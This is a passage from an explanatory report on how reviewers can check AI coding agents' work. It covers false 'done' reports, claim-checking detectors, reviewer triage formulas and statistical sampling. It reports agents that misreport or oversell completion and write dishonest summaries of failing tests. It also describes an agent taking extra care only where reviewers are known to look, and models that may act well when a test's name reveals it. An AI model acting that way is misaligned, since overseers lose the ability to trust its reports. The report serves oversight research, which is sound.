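The overstated claims often accompany real work. One agent combined two sets of code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded to the wrong place, and the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed. Another agent tested a plug-in with a simulated version of the program it belonged to, then assured the user that it would start normally. It froze on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest a more faithful report, saying that the simulated test had passed but that starting the plug-in in the real program still had to be checked.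 A reviewer could then see what to check.

Severe cases are much rarer. An AI judge looked for them in 8,600 real coding sessions, some of them also from SWE-chat, and found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. A case counted as severe if the agent blatantly misled the user or if the false claim had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. The 37.24% figure also includes minor slips, such as a miscounted list of files. The judge's instructions were designed to avoid false alarms about severe cases, so 1.8% may be an underestimate. At that rate, 435 sessions would contain only about 8 severe cases, too few to measure what share of them an agent flags. A team would need a far larger archive or planted cases to measure that.

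### Checking reports against the records

A second model can find most of these false claims if it compares them with the records. Yang and colleagues built a checker called FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out each checkable claim, search the agent's earlier actions for evidence and explain its verdict. For comparison, they gave the same model the same records and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report.

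FaithDetector had a macro-F1 of 93.06%, against 80.42% for the simple question. F1 combines precision p and recall r into one number, 2pr/(p + r). Macro-F1 averages the F1 for false claims, which was 88.9% for FaithDetector, and the F1 for sound claims, which was 97.2%. The F1 for sound claims raises the average but matters less to someone looking for errors.

The published rates imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims in the comparison were false or unsupported. FaithDetector caught 421 of them and raised 42 false alarms, while the simple question caught 289 and raised 78. In one case that only FaithDetector caught, an agent claimed to have built a list that loads more entries as the user scrolls, but the code used a "Load more" button.

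This is strong evidence for checking reports claim by claim against records. However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the list of common problems that guided FaithDetector. The recall figure counts only errors the human annotators found, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the annotations may share some mistakes with the detector.

### Admissions are more reliable than claims of success

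Wang and colleagues compared 61 final reports by coding agents, from two groups of tasks, with the records of the work. The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that asserted completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. If the nine contradictions had been spread at random over the 61 reports, the chance of all nine falling among the 40 would be less than 2%.

Reviewers can therefore usually trust an admission of failure and spend their time checking claims of success. A reviewer who checked 20 of these reports at random would find about three contradicted ones, or an average of 4.5 if they picked only from the reports that claimed completion.

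But 21 reports are a small sample, and finding no contradictions in them is consistent with a true contradiction rate of up to about 13%. An agent that accurately reports one missing feature may also leave out another, and the comparison looked for contradicted statements, not omissions. Admissions therefore seem to have high precision, but their recall is unknown.

Work can also be bad even when the records don't contradict the agent's claim to have completed it. On the tasks that required building a new agent, the results averaged 11.2 out of 100 on the hidden cases, and 20 of 50 scored zero. Yet only six of the 42 final reports conflicted with the records. Many reports seem to have accurately described the agent's own testing, which had missed the faults. Checking a report against its records can reveal false reporting, but finding bad work requires testing the work itself.

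The records can also be misleading. In a third group of tasks, coding agents added features to existing agents. While running, 13 of the 33 resulting agents made claims that their own logs or results contradicted. One said a set of file changes had been applied exactly once, when none had been. Its log contained a "completed" entry, so a reviewer had to look at the files to see the problem.

### Errors that survive training

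Every test set contains the errors of a particular model, and training can change which errors the next model makes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training a model on human approval makes the errors that people notice rarer, because only those lower its reward. The remaining errors will then be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The argument mainly concerns work with no clear test of success, where human judgement is unreliable, such as deciding what an experiment implies.

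Some of these errors may also be unlike any a person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming (the pursuit of hidden goals) and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test might see the name and behave well. A reviewer looking for typical human mistakes could read the whole test without considering the file name.

Evidence also suggests that training makes agents more honest. Digital Applied (2026) reports a test from Anthropic's document on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which models summarised coding sessions with failing tests and missing features. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. False reports of this kind were the most common in Yang and colleagues' study.

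A new model can make fewer errors than an older one while reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose the older model makes 50 errors in 1,000 claims, and careful reviewers would recognise 40 of them. Training removes 36 of those 40 and none of the other 10. The new model makes only 14 errors, but reviewers who read everything would catch 4 of them, or 29%, down from 80%. They would also overestimate the progress, because the errors they can recognise fell by 90% while the total fell by 72%.

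The test with failing code measures recognisable errors, since the failures appear in the session, where the model can report them. It is good evidence that newer models are more willing to report problems they encounter, but it provides little evidence about errors that neither the model nor its graders notice. Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument but no measurements, and nobody knows how large the overlooked share is in practice. Where training relies on tests instead of human approval, the same reasoning suggests that errors will collect in whatever the tests don't cover. That would fit the finding that current models can barely distinguish correct from incorrect code that agents had already tested and submitted.

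Measuring the share of errors that are overlooked requires answers that do not depend on the usual reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues propose using research problems that people have already solved but whose results came out too late for the model's training data. They also suggest taking questions that experts can judge and non-experts can't, then seeing how well the non-experts do with the agent's help. In a third proposal, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. A company could build a similar test from its own archive by collecting faults that were found only months after reviewers had approved the work. It should build a new set for each new model, because flags that catch an old model's errors may miss those that remain in the new one after training.

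## Choosing what to check with limited reviewer time

An agent whose flags do well in tests can still flag more items than reviewers have time to check. The obvious solution is to start with the items most likely to be wrong, and this does work better than checking at random. For AI translations of Pali texts, *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) estimated that reviewing the riskiest 20% would catch 40% of the major errors. (A panel of language models decided what counted as an error.)

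The item most likely to be wrong is not always the best one to check first. The reviewer may be unable to correct it, the error may do little harm, or the check may take an hour, long enough to check six other items.

### The value of a check

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, combine these considerations in one formula:

review value = (probability of error × fixability × impact) / cost of the check.

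Fixability is the chance that review can correct the error. Impact is the harm the error would do, including any errors it would cause in later items. The resource that review uses is usually the reviewer's time.

Suppose a report contains a sweeping conclusion and a figure copied from a table, and both take equally long to check. The conclusion has an error probability of 0.8, a fixability of 0.1 and an impact of 2, so it scores 0.8 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.16. The figure has an error probability of 0.4, a fixability of 1.0 and an impact of 1, so it scores 0.40. The reviewer should check the figure first, although it is half as likely to be wrong and would do half as much harm. It is easier to fix because the right number is in the table, whereas correcting the conclusion might mean redoing the analysis.

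The formula makes calibration more important because its ranking depends on the size of each probability, whereas ranking by risk alone depends only on their order. One agent in the 1,000-claim example gave its flagged claims a 10% chance of being wrong and the others 1%. An unflagged claim with an impact of 12 would then score 0.12 and rank above a flagged claim with an impact of 1, which would score 0.10. The true error rates are 37.5% for flagged claims and 2.2% for the others, so the flagged claim should score 0.375 and rank above the unflagged one, which should score about 0.26. Reviewers should therefore recalibrate the probabilities before using the formula.

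Ranking also doesn't settle whether the items near the bottom are worth checking. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) bases that decision on the chance of error before review (p), the chance that remains after it (e), the loss from an error (L) and the cost of the review (k). Review is worthwhile when (p − e)L is greater than k. The earlier cutoff of about 8%, for a ten-minute check and a two-hour repair, assumed that reviewers catch every error. If they miss 30% of errors, the cutoff rises to about 12%.

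A correction also has no value if it doesn't change what anyone does. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, tested this with an AI model and five radiologists' recorded readings of 500 chest X-rays. They ranked cases by how much a radiologist's reading was likely to improve the decision, which they estimated from that radiologist's other readings. They counted a decision as correct if it agreed with most of the other four radiologists. With time to review 10% of cases, reviewing the top-ranked ones raised the share of correct decisions by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 7.4 for reviewing the cases where the model was least certain and 3.9 for reviewing cases at random.

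In those results, both kinds of mistake counted equally. When a false alarm counted five times as much as a missed disease, review brought almost no benefit under any ranking. The model then reported a disease only when its predicted probability was very high, and a radiologist's reading seldom changed the decision. Similarly, a doubtful market estimate in an agent's report isn't worth checking if the recommendation would be the same at half or double the figure.

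### Testing the formula

Park and colleagues tested their formula on 720 answers based on 120 facts from financial reports and scientific papers. Half the answers contained a deliberate error of one of five types. With checks limited to 20% of the answers, or 144, they compared a ranking by risk alone with one that multiplied the same risk score by fixability and impact. The second ranking relied on a guess at the type of error, based on the answer and its source.

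The two rankings left nearly equal shares of the wrong answers unreviewed, 0.605 and 0.600. With 144 checks and 360 wrong answers, the lowest possible share is 0.600. But the share still wrong after repair was 0.881 when ranking by risk alone and 0.716 when ranking by the formula, because the formula picked about 102 repairable errors, compared with about 43 for risk alone.

Part of this gain comes from comparing the formula with a weak baseline, the risk ranking. About 44% of the wrong answers were repairable, so 142 wrong answers chosen at random would have included about 63 repairable ones, more than the risk ranking found. With a different risk score, the formula made a smaller improvement, reducing the share still wrong from 0.767 to 0.667. When only 5% of answers were wrong, as in the 1,000-claim example, the formula cut that share from 0.632 to 0.551.

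The experiment used no human reviewers. Park and colleagues assigned fixability and impact by error type, and used fixed rules to decide which errors counted as repaired. These rules did not use the fixability scores, but they also depended heavily on error type. The experiment therefore mostly confirms that favouring repairable types of error leads to more repairs. It provides little evidence about how well a team could estimate fixability in real work. The fixability score combined an estimate of whether the evidence showed what to correct with an estimate of how clear the correction was. Adding 0.2 to both estimates removed the advantage over using risk alone, with 0.888 of the errors left in place compared with 0.881 for risk alone.

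A team could replace these assumptions with its own records. If reviewers note the type of each error they confirm, how long the check took and whether they could correct the error, they will have usable estimates of checking time and how often errors can be corrected after a few hundred checks.

### Many easy repairs or a few grave errors

The formula led to more repairs but left some errors unreviewed. The table shows the score Park and colleagues assigned to each type of error and the share of each type that the formula left unreviewed in one run.

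| Type of error | Fixability | Impact | Fixability × impact | Left unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 6.7% |
| Reversed direction, such as a rise reported as a fall | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 50.0% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 78.3% |
| Conclusion that does not match the evidence | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 62.5% |
| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 100% |

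Reviewers would have seen almost every wrong number but none of the 60 answers that overstated their scope, an error Park and colleagues rated as twice as harmful. An answer suspected of overstating its scope could rank above a suspected wrong number only if it was more than five times as likely to be wrong. Weighted by impact, the share of errors left unreviewed rose from 0.549 under the risk ranking to 0.668 under the formula.

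This doesn't always happen. In a smaller test with 200 answers and risk scores from a language model, the formula slightly improved both measures. But a team that judges its process by the number of errors corrected will tend to favour easy repairs, even though an overstated conclusion may do more damage than all the wrong numbers in a report.

The scoring also gave no credit for blocking an answer by deleting it, rejecting it or passing it to someone else. A reviewer only has to recognise an error to block it, but must also find the right answer to repair it.

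Suppose the sweeping conclusion from the earlier example does 2 units of harm if it is wrong, while leaving it out does 0.5 units. Blocking a wrong version then prevents a net 1.5 units of harm, and the check is worth 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, three times as much as checking the figure. This assumes the reviewer always recognises the error. If the reviewer recognised it only a third of the time, the two checks would be equally valuable.

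Blocking an item is worth about as much as repairing it when leaving it out does little harm. If a summary gives the wrong dose of a drug, deleting the dose prevents the harm, and the doctor can look it up. Holding back a wrong payment also works if the payment can wait a day. Blocking is worth much less when people need the item immediately, or when removing one conclusion makes the whole report useless. Reviewers should therefore replace fixability in the formula with the share of the harm that a check would probably prevent, by whatever means.

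### Letting a model choose what people correct

A team could skip the formula and have a model choose the items for review. *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions* (Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this, using answers from Llama 3.3 70B, now an old model. Each experiment had 250 rounds, and in each round the method could send up to five of ten new answers for correction. As in real review, it received no feedback on answers it didn't send.

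In the most direct method, Llama saw all ten answers and chose among them. In another, Llama estimated the probability that each answer needed correction. A third used a small classifier that estimated this probability and learned from the corrections made so far. A control used random scores.

Except when Llama chose directly, an answer went for correction if

p > α + βc,

where p is its score and c is the cost of checking it. After each round, α rises if too many of the checked answers turned out to be right, and β is set just high enough to keep within the budget. Mirrokni and colleagues prove that a rule of this form is the best possible when p is the true probability of a correction and the aim is to miss as few errors as possible within limits on cost and unnecessary checks.

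The table gives recall, then precision, for each method.

| Questions | Share of answers wrong | Random scores | Llama chooses from ten | Llama scores each answer | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 27% | 15%, 25% | 62%, 44% | 69%, 47% | 78%, 47% |
| Academic multiple choice | 47% | 40%, 47% | 24%, 47% | 29%, 47% | 70%, 66% |
| Short factual questions | 56% | 11%, 57% | 22%, 75% | 28%, 76% | 41%, 75% |
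| Graduate-level science | 46% | 47%, 46% | 31%, 45% | 62%, 58% | 64%, 59% |

On the two multiple-choice sets (the academic and science questions), Llama's direct choices were no better than chance, since the answers it chose were wrong about as often as its answers overall. In all four sets, asking for a probability for each answer gave higher precision than asking the model to choose, and the same was true when Mirrokni and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B. Some of the differences were tiny, but they favour collecting a probability for every item and using a fixed rule to select which ones to check.

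The recall figures are hard to compare because the methods used different amounts of the budget. On the academic questions, the published figures imply that Llama selected only about 600 answers out of a budget of 1,250, while the classifier used almost the whole budget. The classifier's higher precision on these questions shows that it also ranked the answers better.

The classifier may have had an advantage that it would lack in practice, because Mirrokni and colleagues drew the answers repeatedly from a fixed collection. With 2,500 draws from 500 maths problems, the same answer came up about five times on average, so the classifier had often already learned from that answer's correction. Most claims in a new report would be unfamiliar. The classifier also did worse than the model's own scores on maths with Qwen, missing 96 errors compared with 31.

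In these experiments, the researchers labeled an answer as needing correction if it was wrong according to the benchmark, and no people made the corrections. A person who examined 200 of the answers agreed with 96.5% of the labels. Every error counted equally, so the results don't show whether any method would find the most harmful errors.

### Items that take different amounts of time

When checks take different amounts of time, a reviewer can start with the items that have the most value per minute. This usually works well, but it can waste time when one check would take up much of the time available. Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes. One item takes 10 minutes to check and is worth 2 points, and another takes 60 minutes and is worth 9. The short check has the higher value per minute, 0.20 points against 0.15, but it leaves too little time for the long one, so the reviewer ends up with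 2 points instead of 9.

Choosing the most valuable set of checks for a fixed amount of reviewer time is a knapsack problem. A simple method is to select checks in order of value per minute until the next one doesn't fit, then compare their total value with that of the single most valuable check. The better of the two always achieves at least half the best possible total, provided every check would fit in the available time alone. The loss is usually far smaller when each check takes only a few minutes of a long session.

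Someone also has to estimate how long each check will take. Mirrokni and colleagues based their estimates on answer length, so an answer twice as long as the median counted as taking twice as long to check, with limits of 0.25 and 4 times the median. In that test, when the model chose directly what to check, it often used less of the budget but missed more errors. Length is a crude guide because a reviewer can check a long table against its source in a minute, while a one-line causal claim may take all afternoon. The sample flag request has the agent suggest the quickest decisive test, which is probably a better basis for the estimate.

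### Near-duplicates

A ranked list can fill up with claims that are doubtful for the same reason. Suppose 15 claims come from one table that the agent may have misread, and there is a 60% chance that all of them are wrong and a 40% chance that all are right. They would be at the top of any list ranked by risk. Checking all 15 finds nine errors on average, but checking one shows whether the rest are wrong too. If reviewers use the other 14 checks on other flagged claims, 37.5% of which are wrong, they find about five more errors.

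Researchers in active learning, the study of which examples people should label to train a model, have the same problem. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, trained a model to recognise handwritten digits using a data set with three almost identical copies of each image. Choosing the ten highest-scoring images in each round gave worse results than choosing at random. They avoided this by picking images one at a time and scoring each for what it added to those already picked. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) lists simpler remedies, such as adding randomness to the scores or choosing a varied subset of the top items, but notes that these need tuning for each data set.

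Reviewers can get much of the benefit of checking every claim by grouping claims that share a source, a calculation or a template, and checking one from each group first. If that claim is wrong, they should correct the whole group. If it is right, it is sensible to check another claim from the group, unless the claims must all be right or all be wrong.

According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), when a fixed program makes the same kind of code change in many places, Meta reviews the program once instead of reviewing each change. When a language model writes the changes, each one may differ, so each goes through its own automated risk scoring and review.

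### Mandatory checks

Some items need a check no matter how low they score. A payment to a new supplier might have a 0.1% chance of being wrong and never reach the top of a ranked list, but if it is wrong, the money may be impossible to recover. If reviewers rely on the formula for such items, one overconfident probability from the agent is enough to let the payment through unchecked.

Financial auditors examine such items individually instead of including them in a sample. Under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US audit regulator PCAOB, this applies to any item for which auditors can't justify the risk of relying on a sample, such as one where a single misstatement could exceed the total error they are prepared to tolerate. Meta has a similar rule for code, according to Adams and colleagues. Changes to open-source code or to code covered by US financial-reporting law always go to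 a person, whatever their risk score.

One natural way to choose which of an agent's actions to check is by whether someone could undo them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes, from those that change nothing to those that nobody can reverse, such as sending information to outsiders. Their software asks for approval of actions in the three classes hardest to undo, and treats any action it doesn't recognise as irreversible.

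Under one definition, an action is fully reversible only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, whoever took the action can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Even then, undoing the action can cause new damage. In tests, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased changes that someone else had made since. Reversibility is also separate from severity, because a reversible action may do serious harm before someone undoes it.

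Approvals of this kind take up a lot of reviewer time. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to records of 1,209 ordinary agent runs, the rules would have required approval for 1,904 actions, about 22% of the total. People may also disagree about the classes. One author, working with AI suggestions, rated 148 tools and matched the draft classification on only 75, mostly because his ratings were stricter.

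A short list of mandatory checks reduces the number of errors found by much less than a long one. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 claims in the example are mandatory and no more likely to be wrong than the rest. Reviewers would find one or two errors among them and about 26 more by using their other 70 checks on flagged claims. The total is about 28 errors, compared with 30 if they had followed the flags alone. They would find slightly fewer if they also kept some checks for a random sample of the unflagged claims.

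People who understand the consequences should write the list of mandatory items before the agent starts work. If the agent decided which of its actions were irreversible, an error it could not detect might also keep the item off the list. When the list has more items than reviewers have time to check, ranking them doesn't help, because every item must be checked. The team then has to find more reviewer time, postpone some of the work or stop the agent from taking those actions.

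## Sampling the work the agent did not flag

So far, reviewers have chosen items to check because the agent doubted them, an error would be serious, or a rule requires the check. To estimate how many errors the agent missed, they also need to check some unflagged items at random. In the 1,000-claim example, reviewers check all 80 flagged claims and find 30 errors. They have 20 checks left for the 920 unflagged claims, and don't know that 20 of those claims are wrong.

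### What checks of flagged claims leave open

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) calculates the lowest and highest error rates that a set of checks leaves possible, by assuming first that every unchecked item is right and then that every one is wrong. Of the 80 flagged claims that were checked, 50 were right, so the error rate of the whole report could be anywhere from 3% to 95%.

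Checking 20 more claims hardly narrows this range. Even if all 20 are right, the upper limit only falls to 93%. But if the reviewers drew those claims at random from the remainder, they can dismiss the possibility that 930 claims in the report are wrong, because 20 random draws would then almost never all be right. They can't dismiss it if they chose the 20 claims themselves, because they may have chosen unusually good ones.

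The same problem arises when people read the largest or most doubtful items first. Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, points out that each item then has either a 100% or a 0% chance of being checked. People can't make an unbiased estimate for the unread items without further assumptions, such as trusting a model's predictions about them.

The agent should not choose the sample or be able to predict it. If reviewers always check every fiftieth claim, an agent could take more care over those claims than over the rest. It could do this without intending to deceive, because training that rewards work for passing review would favour care in the places reviewers look. The safest procedure is to wait until the agent has handed over its work and its flags, then draw the sample with a random number generator that the agent can't access. The draw should cover every unflagged item,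 including the dull ones that a person picking by eye would skip.

### The rule of three

Suppose the 20 random checks find no errors. If a share p of the unflagged claims is wrong, the chance of finding none is about (1 − p)²⁰. At p = 14% this chance is just under 5%, so the reviewers can rule out error rates above about 14% with 95% confidence. But at a 14% error rate, the agent would have missed almost 130 errors, and its recall would be only 19%.

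For n clean checks, the limit is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is about 3% after 100 clean checks and about 1% after 300. The rule applies only when the checks find no errors. After one error, the limit is about 4.7/n.

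Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a small sample with no errors can give a misleading impression of perfect recall. In the example, the 20 checks will most likely find no errors, and even 100 random checks would miss all 20 errors about one time in ten.

### Estimating how many errors the agent missed

Now suppose the team checks the 80 flagged claims plus a random sample of 100 unflagged ones, and finds 2 errors among the unflagged ones. At that rate, the 920 unflagged claims would contain about 18.4 errors. The agent flagged 30 errors, so its estimated recall is 30/48.4, or 62%.

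That is close to the true 60%, but the reviewers could easily have found no errors or five. The 95% interval for the number of missed errors runs from 3 to 62, which puts recall between 33% and 91%. So 180 checks are too few to establish whether the agent flags most of its errors, even though they cover nearly a fifth of the report.

Lawyers have the same difficulty when they search huge document collections for material relevant to a lawsuit. Software picks out the likely documents, and reviewers sample the rest to estimate elusion, the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), the field developed an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, because that number gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that vendors let clients believe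 the same margin applies to recall.

A larger version of the example shows how a small margin of error on the rate of missed errors can leave a wide one on recall. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 claims and flags 3,000 of its 5,000 errors. The other 2,000 are among 92,000 unflagged claims, a rate of 2.2%. A margin of 2 points either side of that rate would allow from 160 to 3,840 missed errors, and so a recall between 44% and 95%. The sample is more precise than this, because the 2-point figure assumes the worst case, in which half the claims are wrong. At a rate of 2.2% the margin is about 0.6 points, but that still leaves recall between 54% and 67%.

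A team with a small budget can pool its random checks across many reports. Checking 20 items in each of 50 similar reports gives 1,000 checks, which would find about 22 errors and narrow the interval for recall to roughly 50% to 70%. This takes no more time than the original plan, but the result is an average over the 50 reports, so it can't show whether a particular report is sound.

If a random check finds an error and reviewers then check other claims that may be wrong for the same reason, they should leave those checks out of the estimate, because they picked those claims on suspicion rather than at random.

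### Combining the groups into one estimate

Pooling all 180 checks would greatly overstate the report's error rate, because flagged claims make up 8% of the report but 44% of the checks.

The solution is to treat the flagged and unflagged claims as separate strata, groups that reviewers sample separately, and to weight each group's error rate by its size. If W is a group's share of all items and e is the share of its checked items that are wrong, the stratified estimate is

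W₁e₁ + W₂e₂ + …

Here it is 0.08 × 37.5% + 0.92 × 2% = 4.84%, or about 48 errors.

If the agent states its confidence in every item as a probability, a team can divide the items into several strata, such as below 60%, from 60% to 80%, and above 80%. The probabilities don't need to be well calibrated, because they only determine which stratum an item joins. The stratum sizes are known exactly, and random sampling within each stratum gives an unbiased estimate of its error rate, so the overall estimate would be valid even if the agent gave its highest confidence to its worst claims.

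Calibration can be very poor. On MMMU-Pro, a set of questions about images, Choi and colleagues found models whose average stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by as much as 59.6 percentage points. Better confidence scores make the estimate more precise because they separate items with different error rates. If the scores are useless, all the groups have similar error rates, and a sample spread in proportion to group size gives about as precise an estimate as an ordinary random sample.

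### Dividing the checks among the groups

There are three standard ways to divide the checks. Equal allocation gives every group the same number, and proportional allocation gives each group a number in proportion to W, its share of all items. Neyman allocation also accounts for how mixed each group is, by setting the number of checks in proportion to W√(e(1 − e)), where e is now the group's true error rate. The square root is largest when half the group's items are wrong. It is zero when they are all right or all wrong, because one check is enough for a completely uniform group.

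The table applies these rules to 100 checks of the 1,000 claims and compares the results with those from checking every flag first. "Typical error" means the standard error of the estimated error rate.

| | Flagged claims checked | Unflagged claims checked | Typical error | Errors found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 1.9 points | 20 |
| Proportional | 8 | 92 | 1.9 points | 5 |
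| Neyman | 22 | 78 | 1.6 points | 10 |
| All flags first | 80 | 20 | 3.0 points | 30 |

A team that checks every flag first finds three times as many errors as one that uses Neyman allocation, but its estimate of the error rate is about half as precise. It can get a more precise estimate by pooling the random checks from many reports, so it will often make sense to check most of the flags in each report and accept an imprecise estimate for that report alone.

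Equal allocation does as well as proportional allocation here because there are only two groups and the small one is very mixed. It can do much worse when most items have similar confidence and several groups are tiny. Choi and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They sorted the answers into five bands of stated confidence and merged any band with fewer than 25 answers into its neighbour. Then they drew 5,000 samples at each budget, using the answer key in place of human reviewers.

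GPT-5.5's accuracy was 80.54%. With 200 checks, the typical error in estimating it was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation and 2.46 under proportional allocation. Neyman allocation reduced the error to 2.41, but the researchers had to use the answer key to set it. None of the three methods had noticeable bias.

At that accuracy, 200 random checks that ignored confidence would have a typical error of about 2.8 percentage points. Equal allocation did worse, giving about the precision of 75 random checks, because it put too many checks in sparse bands and too few in the bands that held most of the answers. Proportional allocation gave about the precision of 250 random checks, a useful but modest gain.

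Calculations in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) also suggest that avoiding a bad allocation of human reviews matters more than finding the ideal one. In one example, an AI judge rates 1,000 items, and its ratings predict human ratings well for half of them and poorly for the other half. If about two thirds of the human reviews go to the half where the judge is weak, 94 reviews with the judge's help can match the precision of 200 without it. A poor allocation needs 195 reviews for the same precision. But the ideal allocation saved at most 12.9% of reviews compared with sampling both groups at the same rate, and barely 2% when the judge's reliability differed only moderately between the groups.

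Proportional allocation is therefore a sensible default for an estimate. Neyman allocation requires a team to guess the error rates first. Choi and colleagues describe a two-stage version that checks ten random items in each group, then uses the results to divide the remaining budget. If all ten are right, the method treats the group's accuracy as 10.5/11, or about 95%, so that a lucky first sample doesn't make the group look perfectly uniform.

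The final calculation must keep the two stages separate, because a simple average of all the checks would tend to make the error rate look too low when errors are rare. A group whose first ten checks happen to find no errors gets few further checks, so those ten weigh heavily in its average, whereas a group that starts with unusually many errors gets many more checks, so its first ten weigh less. The correct method counts the errors in the first ten items, uses only the second stage to estimate the errors in the rest of the group, and adds the two.

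### How many checks a given margin requires

A team may want to know in advance how many checks it needs. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number that holds whatever the error rate is. If n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of checks in each group, the chance that the stratified estimate is off by ε or more is at most

2 exp(−2ε² / (W₁²/n₁ + W₂²/n₂ + …)).

Under proportional allocation with n checks in total, each group gets nW checks, so its term W²/(nW) simplifies to W/n. The shares W add up to 1, so the terms add up to 1/n, and the limit becomes 2 exp(−2nε²). For this to be no more than δ, the accepted chance of a larger error, the team needs

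n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, both ε and δ are 0.05. The formula gives ln(40)/0.005 = 737.8, so 738 checks are enough.

The formula does not include the total number of items, so 738 checks are enough to estimate the overall error rate whether the agent makes 10,000 claims or 10 million. The number of checks does depend on how they are divided between groups. If the groups make up 8% and 92% of the work, splitting the checks equally would require about 1,260 for the same guarantee.

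This number is cautious, and in the simulation the estimates missed their margins less often than the inequality allows. If the error rate is near 5%, the usual approximation based on the normal distribution requires only about 73 random checks for a 5-point margin.

However, a margin of 5 points is too wide when about 5% of claims are wrong, because it can't distinguish an almost perfect report from one with twice the expected number of errors. For a 1-point margin, Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 checks and the normal approximation about 1,800. Both numbers exceed the number of claims in the example report, so a margin that narrow is practical only for large volumes of work.

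### Giving items unequal chances of a check

Sampling by strata is a simple case of a more general method in which each item can have its own probability of being checked. If reviewers check an item with probability q and find it wrong, they count it as 1/q errors. Each wrong item then adds q × 1/q = 1 error to the total on average, so the total is unbiased. In the example, each flagged claim had a probability of 1 and each unflagged claim had a probability of 100/920. The two errors in the random sample therefore count as 9.2 each, which gives the same estimate of 18.4 missed errors as before.

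Unequal chances are particularly useful when some errors matter far more than others. Koomullil wanted to know how much American foundations and charities gave to universities for research. Tax filings describe each grant's purpose in a few words, and 799,675 grants worth $126.4 billion had only 121,070 different descriptions. One description, "Education", covered grants worth $13.9 billion.

Three language models and a rule-based program labelled every description as research or not, and people read 651 of them. Koomullil grouped the descriptions by the labels the language models had given them, then gave each one a chance of selection in proportion to the dollars it covered. The descriptions covering the most dollars were certain to be read, while those covering the fewest had a chance of about 1 in 6,000.

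The four AI and rule-based readers' estimates of the research total ranged from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. Koomullil corrected such a figure by adding up a model's predictions for all the descriptions, then using the human sample to estimate how far the predictions were off. Totals from eight sets of predictions spanned the same $2.5 billion range before this correction and agreed to within $0.4 billion after it.

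The same correction works on an agent's stated probabilities. In the 1,000-claim example, one agent gave each flagged claim a 10% chance of being wrong and each of the others 1%, so it expected 17.2 errors in total. The 80 flagged claims contain 30 errors, 22 more than the 8 it expected. The 100 random checks of unflagged claims find 2 errors, 1 more than it expected, and because each check represents 9.2 unflagged claims, that difference adds 9.2 errors. The corrected total is 17.2 + 22 + 9.2 = 48.4 errors, the same as the stratified estimate, even though the stated probabilities were badly wrong.

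In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) use a model's stated confidence to set the chance that a human checks each label. They also adjust how much the estimate relies on the model's labels, and ignore those labels completely if they don't help. In studies of politeness, stance and political bias in text, the method reduced the number of human labels needed by more than 25%.

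Every item needs a reasonable minimum chance of being checked, even if the model is almost certain about it. If a wrong claim has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being checked, reviewers will nearly always miss it, and if they do check it, they will count it as 1,000 errors. Koomullil saw this effect in simulations with 100 human labels. Choosing texts by both dollar amount and the uncertainty implied by an overconfident score gave a typical error of $2.39 billion, compared with $1.31 billion for choosing by dollar amount alone. Basing half of the selection chance on dollar amount alone reduced the error from $2.39 billion to $1.41 billion.

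Directing the checks did help when the score was better. One procedure used its first 25 labels to learn where the AI readers go wrong, then chose the other 75 accordingly. Its typical error was 42% lower than that of sampling by dollars alone. The reduction was only 9% to 36% when Koomullil treated the answers of a single human reader, or of the majority of three, as correct, and it nearly vanished under one setting of the learning method.

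A team also has to decide what it wants to count before drawing the sample. Koomullil's sample was designed to measure dollars, so small texts were very unlikely to be selected and had very large weights when they were. An earlier version of the paper estimated that all three language models had misread 16.8% of texts. Two small texts each counted as more than 5,500 in that estimate, and without them it fell to 4.3%.

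### Allowing for reviewers' mistakes

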